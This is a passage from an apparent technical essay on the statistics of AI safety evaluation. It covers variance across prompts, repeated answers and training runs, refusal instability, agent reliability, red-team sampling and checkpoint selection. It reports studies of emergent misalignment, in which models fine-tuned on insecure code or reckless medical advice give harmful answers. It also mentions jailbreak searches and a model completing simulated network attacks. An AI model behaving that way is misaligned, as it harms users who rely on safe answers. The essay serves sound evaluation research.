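Keller and colleagues recommend a third method, the generalized linear mixed model. A simple version for pass/fail results is

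$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - d_i$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly, $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty. Taking logarithms of the odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The model is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed and the difficulties as random draws from a population of questions. In the GPQA-Diamond comparison, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower intervals.

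It also estimated the difficulty of every question. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Mixed models usually assume that prompt difficulties follow a normal distribution. This is plausible for exam questions, but less so for harmful answers if a model handles almost every prompt safely and fails badly on a few.

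### Ten answers to each of 200 prompts

A chatbot can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time, so testers often collect several answers to each prompt. The variance formula for runs and prompts then applies one layer down. With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{nK}$$

Here the between-prompt variance $\sigma_p^2$ measures how much the true failure rate differs from prompt to prompt. The within-prompt variance $\sigma_a^2$ measures how much answers to the same prompt differ.

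Suppose a tester sends 200 prompts to a released model and collects ten answers to each. The model fails in 10% of the 2,000 answers, with a between-prompt variance of 0.06 and a within-prompt variance of 0.03. For pass/fail results, the two variances add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall failure rate, which gives 0.09 here. These variances would result if the model gave a harmful answer 70% of the time to one prompt in seven and never to the others.

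| What the claim covers | Variance of the average | Standard error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wider population of prompts | 0.06/200 + 0.03/2,000 | 1.8 points | 12.9% |
| These 200 prompts only | 0.03/2,000 | 0.4 points | 10.6% |
| No valid claim: all 2,000 answers counted as independent | 0.09/2,000 | 0.7 points | 11.1% |

Counting all the answers as independent gives a standard error that is too small for the wider population and too large for the 200 prompts. That figure would be correct if the tester had sent 2,000 different prompts and collected one answer to each. Doing so would have cut the standard error for the wider population from 1.8 to 0.7 points, but one answer per prompt does not show which prompts fail occasionally and which always fail.

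Extra answers to the same prompts soon add little precision. With one answer to each of the 200 prompts, the standard error for the wider population would be 2.1 points. Ten answers per prompt would reduce it to 1.8, and unlimited answers only to 1.7. Repetition helps more in Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, which makes the within-question variance twice the between-question variance. Two answers per question then cut the variance of the average by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

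As with the five training runs, a simpler way to get the standard error for the wider population is to average the results for each prompt, take the standard deviation of the 200 averages and divide by √200. The prompt is then the unit of inference. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, follows the same rule when measuring harmful answers, with up to 50 answers per question.

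Ignoring the rule can cause a large error. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four language models to fill in mental health questionnaires as patients from 120 demographic groups. Each request was phrased two ways and each phrasing was repeated 30 times, which gave 28,800 responses. Keough estimated that treating the responses as interchangeable would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small.

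Repeated answers also make it possible to bound a percentile of failure rates across prompts, as a B-basis value bounds a percentile of strength across specimens. In the invented example, the average failure rate is 10%, but one prompt in seven fails 70% of the time, so the average understates the risk for a user who needs one of those prompts. With 200 prompts, the 13th-highest measured rate is a 95% upper bound on the 90th percentile of such rates, whatever their distribution. In the example, this bound would probably be about 70%.

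### Refusals that change from one answer to the next

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, examined how much chatbots' safety decisions vary between answers to the same request. The study tested four fairly small models, with 7 to 12 billion weights each, on 876 harmful requests, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, and at 1 it picks words in proportion to their probabilities. The seeds fix the random choices made while the model writes an answer, not those made during training.

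Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 settings. When only the seed changed, this share averaged 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

A flip rate rises with the number of answers collected per request. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, the chance that it complies at least once is 23% in five answers and 64% in twenty. The share of requests that flip therefore depends partly on the test design and can't replace $\sigma_a^2$ in the variance formula.

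The flip rate also depends on how responses are labeled. Larsen's average over all 20 settings was 24.9%, but it fell to 17.8% when he counted partial compliance as full compliance and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. Some flips were errors by the judge. For one model, 154 requests each produced identical text all five times at temperature 0, yet for nine of them the judge labeled the identical responses differently.

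The instability also varied by topic. In an exploratory breakdown, Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By this measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, as were none of the 15 about self-harm. He assigned the topics by keyword, so the boundaries are rough, but a model's answers seem to vary mostly where it is unclear whether a request is harmful. The study does not show how much answers vary in larger models.

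For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen measured how often a single answer matched the majority label for its request. The match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A tester classifying individual requests as safe or unsafe therefore needs several answers to each at the higher temperature. Random variation between answers affects the average refusal rate over 876 requests much less, because chance refusals and chance compliances largely cancel.

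Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation between answers, unless users will also run the model at 0. For example, if the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions, then at temperature 0 it will always pass the questions where that probability was above one half and always fail those where it was below. This removes the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

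The average can change too. If the probabilities run evenly from one third to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature 0. For a safety test, missing harmful answers is a more worrying error. A model that picks a harmful one-word answer with 5% probability on every prompt would pass every test at temperature 0. The temperature therefore helps define the population of answers, and a bound measured at one setting does not apply at another.

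Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text with all five seeds for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 18%. He attributes the variation to small rounding differences when a graphics chip processes many requests together. In Keough's study, the severity category of about a third of simulated patients changed between two answers to the same prompt at the providers' default settings. Temperature 0 reduced such changes by 36 percentage points for one model but made no clear difference for another.

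### Agents that succeed only sometimes

Many newer systems are agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running software, searching files or using websites. Two attempts at the same task can diverge at any step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore distinguishes consistent outcomes from consistency in the actions an agent takes and in the time and money it uses.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on the same research, which covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. It reports that agents often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which includes consistency, improved only slightly.

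The comment distinguishes between agents that fail on the same tasks every time and agents whose failures move from task to task. Under the variance formula, this difference changes the bound. Suppose two agents each fail 10% of the time on 200 tasks, with ten attempts per task. Agent A always fails the same 20 tasks, so all its variance lies between tasks. Its standard error is 2.1 points for the wider population of tasks and zero for the 200 tested. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing each attempt at any task, so all its variance lies within tasks, and its standard error is 0.7 points for both populations. Treating all 2,000 attempts as independent is therefore valid for agent B but badly wrong for agent A. Agent A may still be safer to use, because its operator can learn which tasks to withhold from it.

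Recent agents fall between these extremes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives coding agents five attempts at each software engineering task and awards partial credit. Across attempts at the same task, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average standard deviation of 7.3 points, compared with 13.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Which agent is better depends on whether the user can make several attempts and check the results.

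Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, varied most between attempts on individual tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Its total score was still the steadiest, varying by only about 0.4 points, because the ups and downs on individual tasks cancelled out. A stable benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that an agent will behave the same way on repeated attempts.

Running an agent repeatedly is expensive, so testers often have only a few attempts per task. An agent that succeeds half the time has a one-in-sixteen chance of getting the same result in all five attempts, which would make it look perfectly consistent. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) addresses this by modelling how success rates are spread across tasks, using a mixture of beta distributions (flexible curves for quantities between 0 and 1). Its estimates from five attempts per task were close to the results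 from 80 attempts.

### Subjects, tools and judges

Evaluations often have more than two layers. Questions belong to topics, topics belong to broader subjects, and the tester has to decide which layers to treat as samples. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) set out a method for such data, developed at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They object that Miller's formulas need large samples, whereas a costly agent test may have fewer than 20 results per group. They instead use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates all the layers together. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with little data.

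In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives an overall score of about 78%, mainly because the reasoning benchmarks are longer. The hierarchical model treats the two subjects equally and puts the overall score roughly midway between their scores, with a much wider interval. This is a sensible way to summarise two subjects, but they provide very little information about how much a third would differ, as with training runs. The width of the interval must therefore depend heavily on what the analysts assumed before seeing the data.

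Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for exams and human raters, addresses the same problem by splitting the variance of scores among all the conditions of a test. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to 22 agent benchmarks. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy and colleagues calculated how reliably a benchmark ranks models when the scaffold may change:

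$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + E}, \qquad E = \frac{V_{\text{task}}}{t} + \frac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{a} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{ta}$$

$V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and $E$ is the variance that can disturb their ranking. $V_{\text{task}}$ is the variance due to some tasks suiting some models better than others, $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ is the same for scaffolds, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. $t$ is the number of tasks and $a$ is the number of scaffolds. If $R$ is 1, the ranking is perfectly reliable.

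Adding tasks shrinks every part of $E$ except $V_{\text{scaffold}}/a$. With the few scaffolds in the data, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for models on their own. A developer who tests a model in one scaffold can therefore make a fairly precise claim about that combination, but should be cautious about extending the claim to customers who build their own scaffolds.

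These coefficients describe rankings, which are easier to get right than bounds. If the set of tasks is unusually easy, every model scores higher and the order stays the same, but a bound on one model's failure rate would be too low.

When a language model scores the answers, the judge adds another layer of variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that if judges disagree about which systems are better, only adding judges, not test questions, reduces the resulting error. Prompt wording also adds variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies the factors that will also vary in use, so that the tester can see where the variance comes from before deciding how many questions, phrasings and repetitions to use.

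### Nobody has a list of future prompts

These formulas all assume that the test prompts are a random sample from the population in the claim. Survey researchers draw such samples from a sampling frame, a list of the population's members such as an electoral register. No such list exists for the prompts that users will send next year. Aircraft engineers have no list of future batches either, but a specification limits what those batches can be like, and chatbot prompts have no such limit. Testers instead take prompts from usage logs, benchmarks or people trying to make the model fail.

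Usage logs come closest to a sampling frame. A random sample of logged prompts includes each kind of request about as often as users send it. The sample is valid for past prompts, but applying the results to future ones assumes that use will not change much. That assumption is weakest for a new model, because its developer has logs only from earlier models and people tend to bring harder tasks to a more capable system. The materials engineers at Wichita had a similar concern about test batches made within a few weeks of one another. In March 2026, NIST researchers wrote of a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings. Sampling prompts after release is one way to check whether an earlier bound still holds.

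Logged prompts come in clusters. One company's software may send thousands of nearly identical requests in a day, so the customer may be the right unit of inference. Logs can also have gaps, for instance if some customers' contracts forbid the developer from storing their requests. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests will usually be missing from a random sample of 2,000.

A benchmark's authors pick topics, write or collect questions, and discard those that seem too easy or ambiguous. Hardy, Azam and colleagues treat the tasks in a benchmark as draws from this process of construction and grading, so the population is all the tasks the same authors might have produced by the same method. They note that a result for new tasks of this kind does not show that the benchmark represents real-world use.

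The mix of prompts can matter far more than the standard error. Suppose half of the 200 prompts in the worked example concern medicine and half concern programming, with failure rates of 19% and 1%, for an average of 10%. If medical questions make up only 5% of actual use, the failure rate for users is 1.9%. The upper bound of 12.9% accounts for the chance selection of prompts within the author's mix, but not for errors in the mix itself. Reweighting the results by topic would help if the medical prompts in the test resemble those that users send.

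Nadaf cites a real case with a similar gap. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure computer code and found that the models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Both figures are correct, each for its own set of questions.

Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from doing well merely because they were in its training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. But researchers and other experts volunteer the datasets, so the questions still reflect what those contributors choose to offer.

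Prompts from adversaries are the least like a random sample. Developers hire testers, known as red teams, to find requests that get around a model's safety training. A red team rewords prompts based on the model's answers and keeps the versions that work, so whether a prompt enters the collection depends on whether the model failed on it. If a red team submits 50 successful attacks, the failure rate in its collection is 100%, even if only one ordinary prompt in a million would cause a failure. The percentage reflects how long the team searched and which results it kept. No prompt had a known chance of selection, so the percentage can't be generalized to a larger population.

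The same difficulty affects good results. Suppose the developer retrains the model until it refuses all 50 attacks. The exact formula for zero failures in 50 independent tests gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. This bound doesn't apply to new attacks, because the developer chose the fixes to suit these 50 and the next attacker will search for whatever still works.

An attacker can also repeat a prompt until the model gives a harmful answer. If the model does so 1% of the time, a hundred independent tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A bound on the average answer is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

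One successful red-team attack proves that the model can fail in that way. To make a statistical claim, the developer could sample attackers instead of prompts. If the developer picks 29 people at random from a large pool of qualified testers, gives each of them a week, and none succeeds, then with 95% confidence fewer than 10% of the pool would succeed. This bound applies only to people in that pool, working for a week with the methods they know today.

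## Checkpoints from one training run

A developer who can afford only one full training run still gets many sets of weights, because the run saves checkpoints along the way. Testing them requires no extra training. If they could be treated as batches, ten checkpoints would provide the estimate of between-run variance that a single model can't.

Suppose the developer in the five-run example had trained only run 3 and had tested its last ten checkpoints. Their failure rates average 0.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. With the tolerance factor for ten observations, the bound for 90% of runs would be

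$$0.8 + 2.355 \times 0.1 \approx 1.04\%$$

Three of the other four runs in the example exceed it, at 1.2, 1.4 and 2.6%. The calculation fails because all ten checkpoints belong to run 3.

### Why neighbouring checkpoints are alike

The failure rate of checkpoint $t$ in run $i$ can be written as

$$r_{it} = \mu + b_i + c_{it}$$

where $\mu$ and $b_i$ are the recipe's average and the run's own shift, as before, and $c_{it}$ is the distance of that checkpoint from the run's usual level. The differences among one run's checkpoints depend only on $c$. They contain no information about the size of $b$, however many checkpoints the developer tests.

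The values of $c$ are not independent of one another either. Training changes the weights in small steps, so each checkpoint is the previous one plus a little more training. Developers usually shrink the steps towards the end of a run, which makes the last checkpoints especially similar. A simple model assumes that the correlation between two checkpoints is $\varphi$ if they are neighbours, $\varphi^2$ if they are two apart, and so on. The effective sample size of $n$ checkpoints, for estimating the run's usual level, is then

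$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\varphi^k}$$

Ten checkpoints are worth 3.8 independent ones if $\varphi$ is 0.5, and 1.4 if it is 0.9. Correlation also makes the checkpoints look less variable than they are. When $\varphi$ is 0.9, the variance of $c$ among ten neighbouring checkpoints would on average be only 30% of its true variance.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) continued training several copies of a partly trained model, each with the data in a different order, and measured how much the copies' predictions disagreed. The later the copies branched off, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that collecting models from the last part of one run gives much less variety than using separate runs. Successive checkpoints are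 an extreme case, since each shares the entire training history of the one before.

That study measured predictions of ordinary text, and a small disagreement there could still matter for safety. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2026) on branches of one run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The branches differed only in the last 1% of their tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. They still differed in their refusals after identical post-training, which teaches a model to behave as an assistant. A bound measured on one checkpoint therefore may not hold for its neighbour. But as Chang and colleagues point out, the experiment varied only the final slice of one run, so it can't show how much complete runs differ.

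*One Model, Two Paths* (2026) adapts two fixed parent models, using three data orders for each, and warns that the six resulting branches are "not six independent pretraining runs". They repeat only the adaptation, so for a claim about a pretraining recipe they would count as at most two observations, one for each parent model.

### Checkpoint noise as a substitute for seed noise

Many researchers use checkpoints to judge noise anyway, because repeat runs are expensive. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough case for doing so in *Signal and Noise*. They wanted to know which benchmarks give dependable results in small experiments. They trained 20 models with about a billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, and evaluated checkpoints during training.

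Their preferred measure, checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise, is the standard deviation of a benchmark score over the last few checkpoints of one run, divided by the average score. They compared it with three others:

| Measure | How to calculate it | R² with checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise |
|---|---|---|
| Seed noise | Standard deviation of final scores among runs with different starting weights | 0.82 |
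| Data-order noise | Standard deviation of final scores among runs with different data orders | 0.86 |
| Total variation | Average change between successive checkpoints over a whole run, minus the net improvement | 0.95 |

For seed noise and data-order noise, a run's final score is its average over the last checkpoints, which smooths out most of the checkpoint noise. R² is the share of variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other explains. Each data point in the comparison is a benchmark, so the R² figures mean that benchmarks whose scores vary more between checkpoints also tend to vary more between runs. Heineman and colleagues call checkpoint noise a "cheap alternative to seed noise". Their 20 repeat runs took 23,000 GPU hours even at this small size.

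The high correlations are enough for their purpose, because someone choosing between benchmarks needs to know only which is noisier. They divide a benchmark's signal, the spread of scores among different models, by its noise, and use the ratio to decide which benchmarks to trust. The ratio predicted fairly well how often small models would rank training datasets in the same order as larger models did.

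A tolerance bound depends on the actual size of the noise. If seed noise were exactly three times checkpoint noise on every benchmark, R² would be 1, but a margin calculated from checkpoint noise would be a third of the correct width. The correlations therefore don't justify using the checkpoint standard deviation in place of the seed standard deviation. A developer would first have to measure their ratio on repeated runs, and that ratio could be different for a much larger model.

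The advice on how many checkpoints to use has a similar weakness. Heineman and colleagues assume that checkpoint scores are independent and normally distributed. They checked the advice on a model with 7 billion weights by comparing smaller sets of checkpoints with its last 30. They judged 20 checkpoints adequate for 34 of 39 benchmarks, meaning that the standard deviation usually came within 20% of the figure for all 30. However, they treated the spread of the 30 as the true value, so the check can't show whether 30 neighbouring checkpoints understate the real variation. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, sets of five or ten almost never came within 20%. A single checkpoint that scored far from the rest could explain this, but the published table doesn't give enough detail to confirm it.

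Averaging scores across checkpoints reduces the noise between them. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one, agreement between small and large models on the ranking of two datasets rose from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 benchmarks. They note that this reduces only one of many sources of noise.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, use checkpoints to decide whether an improvement is real. They test whether a brief warm-up on artificial symbol sequences helps a language model learn from ordinary text. Most of their comparisons are between one run with the warm-up and one without. They call a gain stable if its average over the checkpoints from 5,000 to 10,000 steps exceeds its standard deviation over those checkpoints. On average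 benchmark performance, 10 of 12 settings met this criterion. This is good evidence that the gain lasted through the second half of those particular runs. But if one run turned out well by chance, all its later checkpoints would benefit, and the gain would look just as stable. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one of the comparisons with three seeds, which can detect this.

Their longer runs also show how misleading a single checkpoint can be. On a grammar test, one model with the warm-up was 3.1 points ahead of its counterpart after 42 billion tokens, 0.7 points behind after 84 billion, and 15.5 points behind after 100 billion.

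### The released checkpoint is a selected one

A random sample of checkpoints would still be a poor guide to the released model, because developers compare candidates on tests and release one that did well.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 1.0%, and the developer tests each on its own sample of 2,000 prompts. By chance, the lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be around 0.7%. If the developer releases that checkpoint and calculates the exact 95% upper bound from the same results, the bound will fall below the true 1.0% about a third of the time, rather than at most one time in twenty. Testing all ten on the same prompts would reduce this effect, because their sampling errors would be mostly the same, but would not remove it. As with run 3, the developer can get a valid bound by testing the released checkpoint again on new prompts, no matter how that checkpoint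 was chosen.

The choice of checkpoint can also change the measured gap between two training methods. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) tests a new method of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. On a 14-billion-weight model, the new method reached its best score, 29.5%, at step 220. The standard method scored 24.7% at that step but rose to 27.4% by step 300. The new method's advantage is therefore 4.8 points at step 220, but 2.1 points if each method is scored at its own peak. The reported standard deviations are around one point, but they come from repeated evaluations of fixed checkpoints, and the paper states that they don't estimate the variance between training seeds.

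If a claim is about the training recipe, the recipe has to include how the checkpoint is selected. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) does this when it tests a self-training method in nine runs with different data-shuffling seeds. It picks each run's checkpoint by the same rule, based on an average score, and all nine beat their baselines on that average. The population is every model that a run followed by this rule could produce. If a developer instead picks a checkpoint by judgement after looking at many results, there is no rule to repeat, and it is unclear which population the released model came from.

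### Misbehaviour that appears late in fine-tuning

It is clearly wrong to treat checkpoints as draws from one population when behaviour changes during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied such a change in emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful answers that Betley and colleagues found after further training (fine-tuning) of models on insecure code.

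Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 code examples. For each model, they trained one copy on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second seed. They gave every copy 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person, and collected three completions of each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The effect is the average score of the secure copy minus that of the insecure copy, which controls for any harm from fine-tuning on code itself.

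Only two of the 12 models showed a significant effect with both seeds. Three showed it with one seed and six with neither, while the remaining model lacked alignment data for the second seed. The table gives the five models with an effect and one of the six without, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05:

| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06* | +4.42* |
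| Qwen3-235B | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37* |

In the last row, the second seed gave a significant result in the opposite direction, with the insecure copy scoring better. A developer who had run only one of the two seeds would not have seen that they disagreed.

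The count of two in 12 is rough. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the threshold with its first seed, at p = 0.051. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base missed it with an effect of 1.34 points, while Qwen3-235B passed with 1.02, so the classification depends on the precision of each test as well as the size of the effect. The tests also treat single completions as observations, so each p-value applies to two particular fine-tuned copies. Two seeds give little evidence about how often the recipe produces the effect. If it did so in half of all runs, both seeds would show it a quarter of the time.

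Fine-tuning lasted about 40 steps, and Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints along the way. DeepSeek-V3.1 was badly misaligned at step 40 with both seeds. At step 8 it did not differ significantly from the copy trained on secure code, although it had already learned 93% of the insecure coding task with one seed and all of it with the other. Across the seven combinations of model and seed that showed a significant effect, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without a significant effect. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long and that stopping early usually avoids it.

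An average over the checkpoints of such a run would not describe any model that anyone would release, because the model changes from harmless to harmful during training. More checkpoints would only show that change in finer detail.

The right moment to stop also differs between runs of the same recipe. For Qwen3-235B, the latest checkpoint without a significant effect was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24 because that had worked in the first would have ended up with a misaligned model. The difference is larger on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Early stopping failed for Llama-3.1-70B with the first seed because the model's truthfulness fell before it had learned any of the task, whereas with the second seed it learned 93% of the task before its truthfulness fell. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base also differed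 between seeds in a similar way.

Schreiber and Goldstein chose each "safe" checkpoint by its test result, working backwards from the end of the run and taking the first checkpoint with a p-value of 0.05 or more. A noisy test can miss moderate misalignment, and searching this way favours checkpoints where the test missed it. Their tests with adversarial prompts, which try to provoke bad behaviour, give some reason for caution. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 held up about as well as the copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

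Early stopping worked less well when the training data was closer to the behaviour under test. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average when they had learned 39% of the task. None learned 90% of the task before becoming misaligned. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives no access to intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3% of its default. This reduced the effect from 2.38 points to 0.56 and kept nearly all of the task performance.

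Both open models with a consistent effect have more than 200 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect grew with model size, but they warn that the correlation is based on 13 models and may be driven by the largest. If the correlation is real, repeat runs of small models could have missed the problem.

### Two checkpoints with ten attempts each

Outside evaluators sometimes test one checkpoint and later receive another. In April and May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The older one finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10.

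The success rate doubled, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test assumes that the two checkpoints are equally capable. It then calculates the probability that randomly dividing the 20 attempts, nine of which succeeded, into two groups of ten would split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. This probability, the two-sided p-value, is about 0.37. With 3 successes for the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed 9 out of 10 to bring the p-value below 0.05. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need nearly 50 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

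The same figures are equally weak evidence that the checkpoints are alike. The exact 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. These results are compatible with either a large improvement or no improvement.

An evaluator who treats each checkpoint's ten attempts as independent can say with 95% confidence that the older checkpoint succeeds at most 61% of the time in this simulation. For the newer one, the limit is 85%. A developer who releases the newer checkpoint can't quote the 61% limit just because the test found no significant difference between the two. With ten attempts per checkpoint, the test would miss most differences worth knowing about.

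## Repeat training runs and underspecification

Measuring between-run variance directly requires repeating the training run. Each repeat takes as much compute as the first run, so most of the evidence comes from small models and from fine-tuning. Most of it also concerns scores on standard benchmarks, which are the easiest results to collect.

### Lucky seeds and finite test sets

Image classifiers take little enough compute to train that researchers can repeat the training thousands of times. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, changing only the seed. Each run made 64 passes through the training data. The networks classified an average of 94.42% of the 10,000 test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points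 between the best and worst runs.

To test whether the 1.4-point gap between runs reflected a difference in quality, Jordan split the test photographs into two halves. If some runs were really better, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

The reason is that a run's mistakes are almost independent of one another. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one particular photograph correctly, and 60.7% did so for another. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. A run's score therefore behaves like the total of 10,000 coin tosses, each with its own bias. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get photograph $i$ wrong, and $n$ is the number of photographs, these tosses alone give the scores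 a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Jordan proves that the small excess, slightly rescaled, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an endless supply of similar photographs:

$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

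Here $V$ is the variance of the measured scores. The five-run example used a similar subtraction, but each model there had its own prompts, so the amount to subtract was $p(1-p)/m$. When all the runs are scored on the same test set, a hard photograph tends to lower every score equally, which adds nothing to the spread. Subtracting $p(1-p)/n$ would therefore remove too much. For the CIFAR-10 runs, that amount corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.23 points, which is more than the total observed spread.

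For the 64-pass runs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is 0.033 points, so about 95% of the variance in scores was noise from the finite test set. Other recipes gave different results:

| Training | Runs | SD of test scores (points) | SD of true accuracy (points) | Share of variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 60,000 | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% |
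| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuning | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuning | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

BERT is a language model that Google published in 2018 in two sizes, BERT-base and BERT-large. Jordan fine-tuned both to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Fine-tuning BERT-large is notoriously unstable, so someone who repeats it many times and keeps the best result will probably get a better model. With BERT-base, most of the apparent gain from doing this would be luck on the validation questions.

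Jordan also tried to trace the variation to one source of randomness. In the 64-pass training, varying only the starting weights produced almost the same spread (0.158 points) as varying the starting weights, the data order and the random image alterations together (0.160). After 128 passes, networks that differed only because a single starting weight had been multiplied by 1.001 disagreed on 5.14% of test photographs, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. A developer therefore can't expect to remove much of the variation by fixing one source of randomness.

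Runs with practically the same true accuracy still gave different answers to about one photograph in twenty. A bound on average accuracy that holds for nearly every run may therefore be little help in predicting the next run's answer on a particular input.

### Repeat runs of language models

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-weight language models on 210 billion tokens each. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The table compares the spread in the ten finished models' scores with the standard error from sampling questions, assuming the questions are independent.

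| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | SD among ten runs (points) | Standard error from questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
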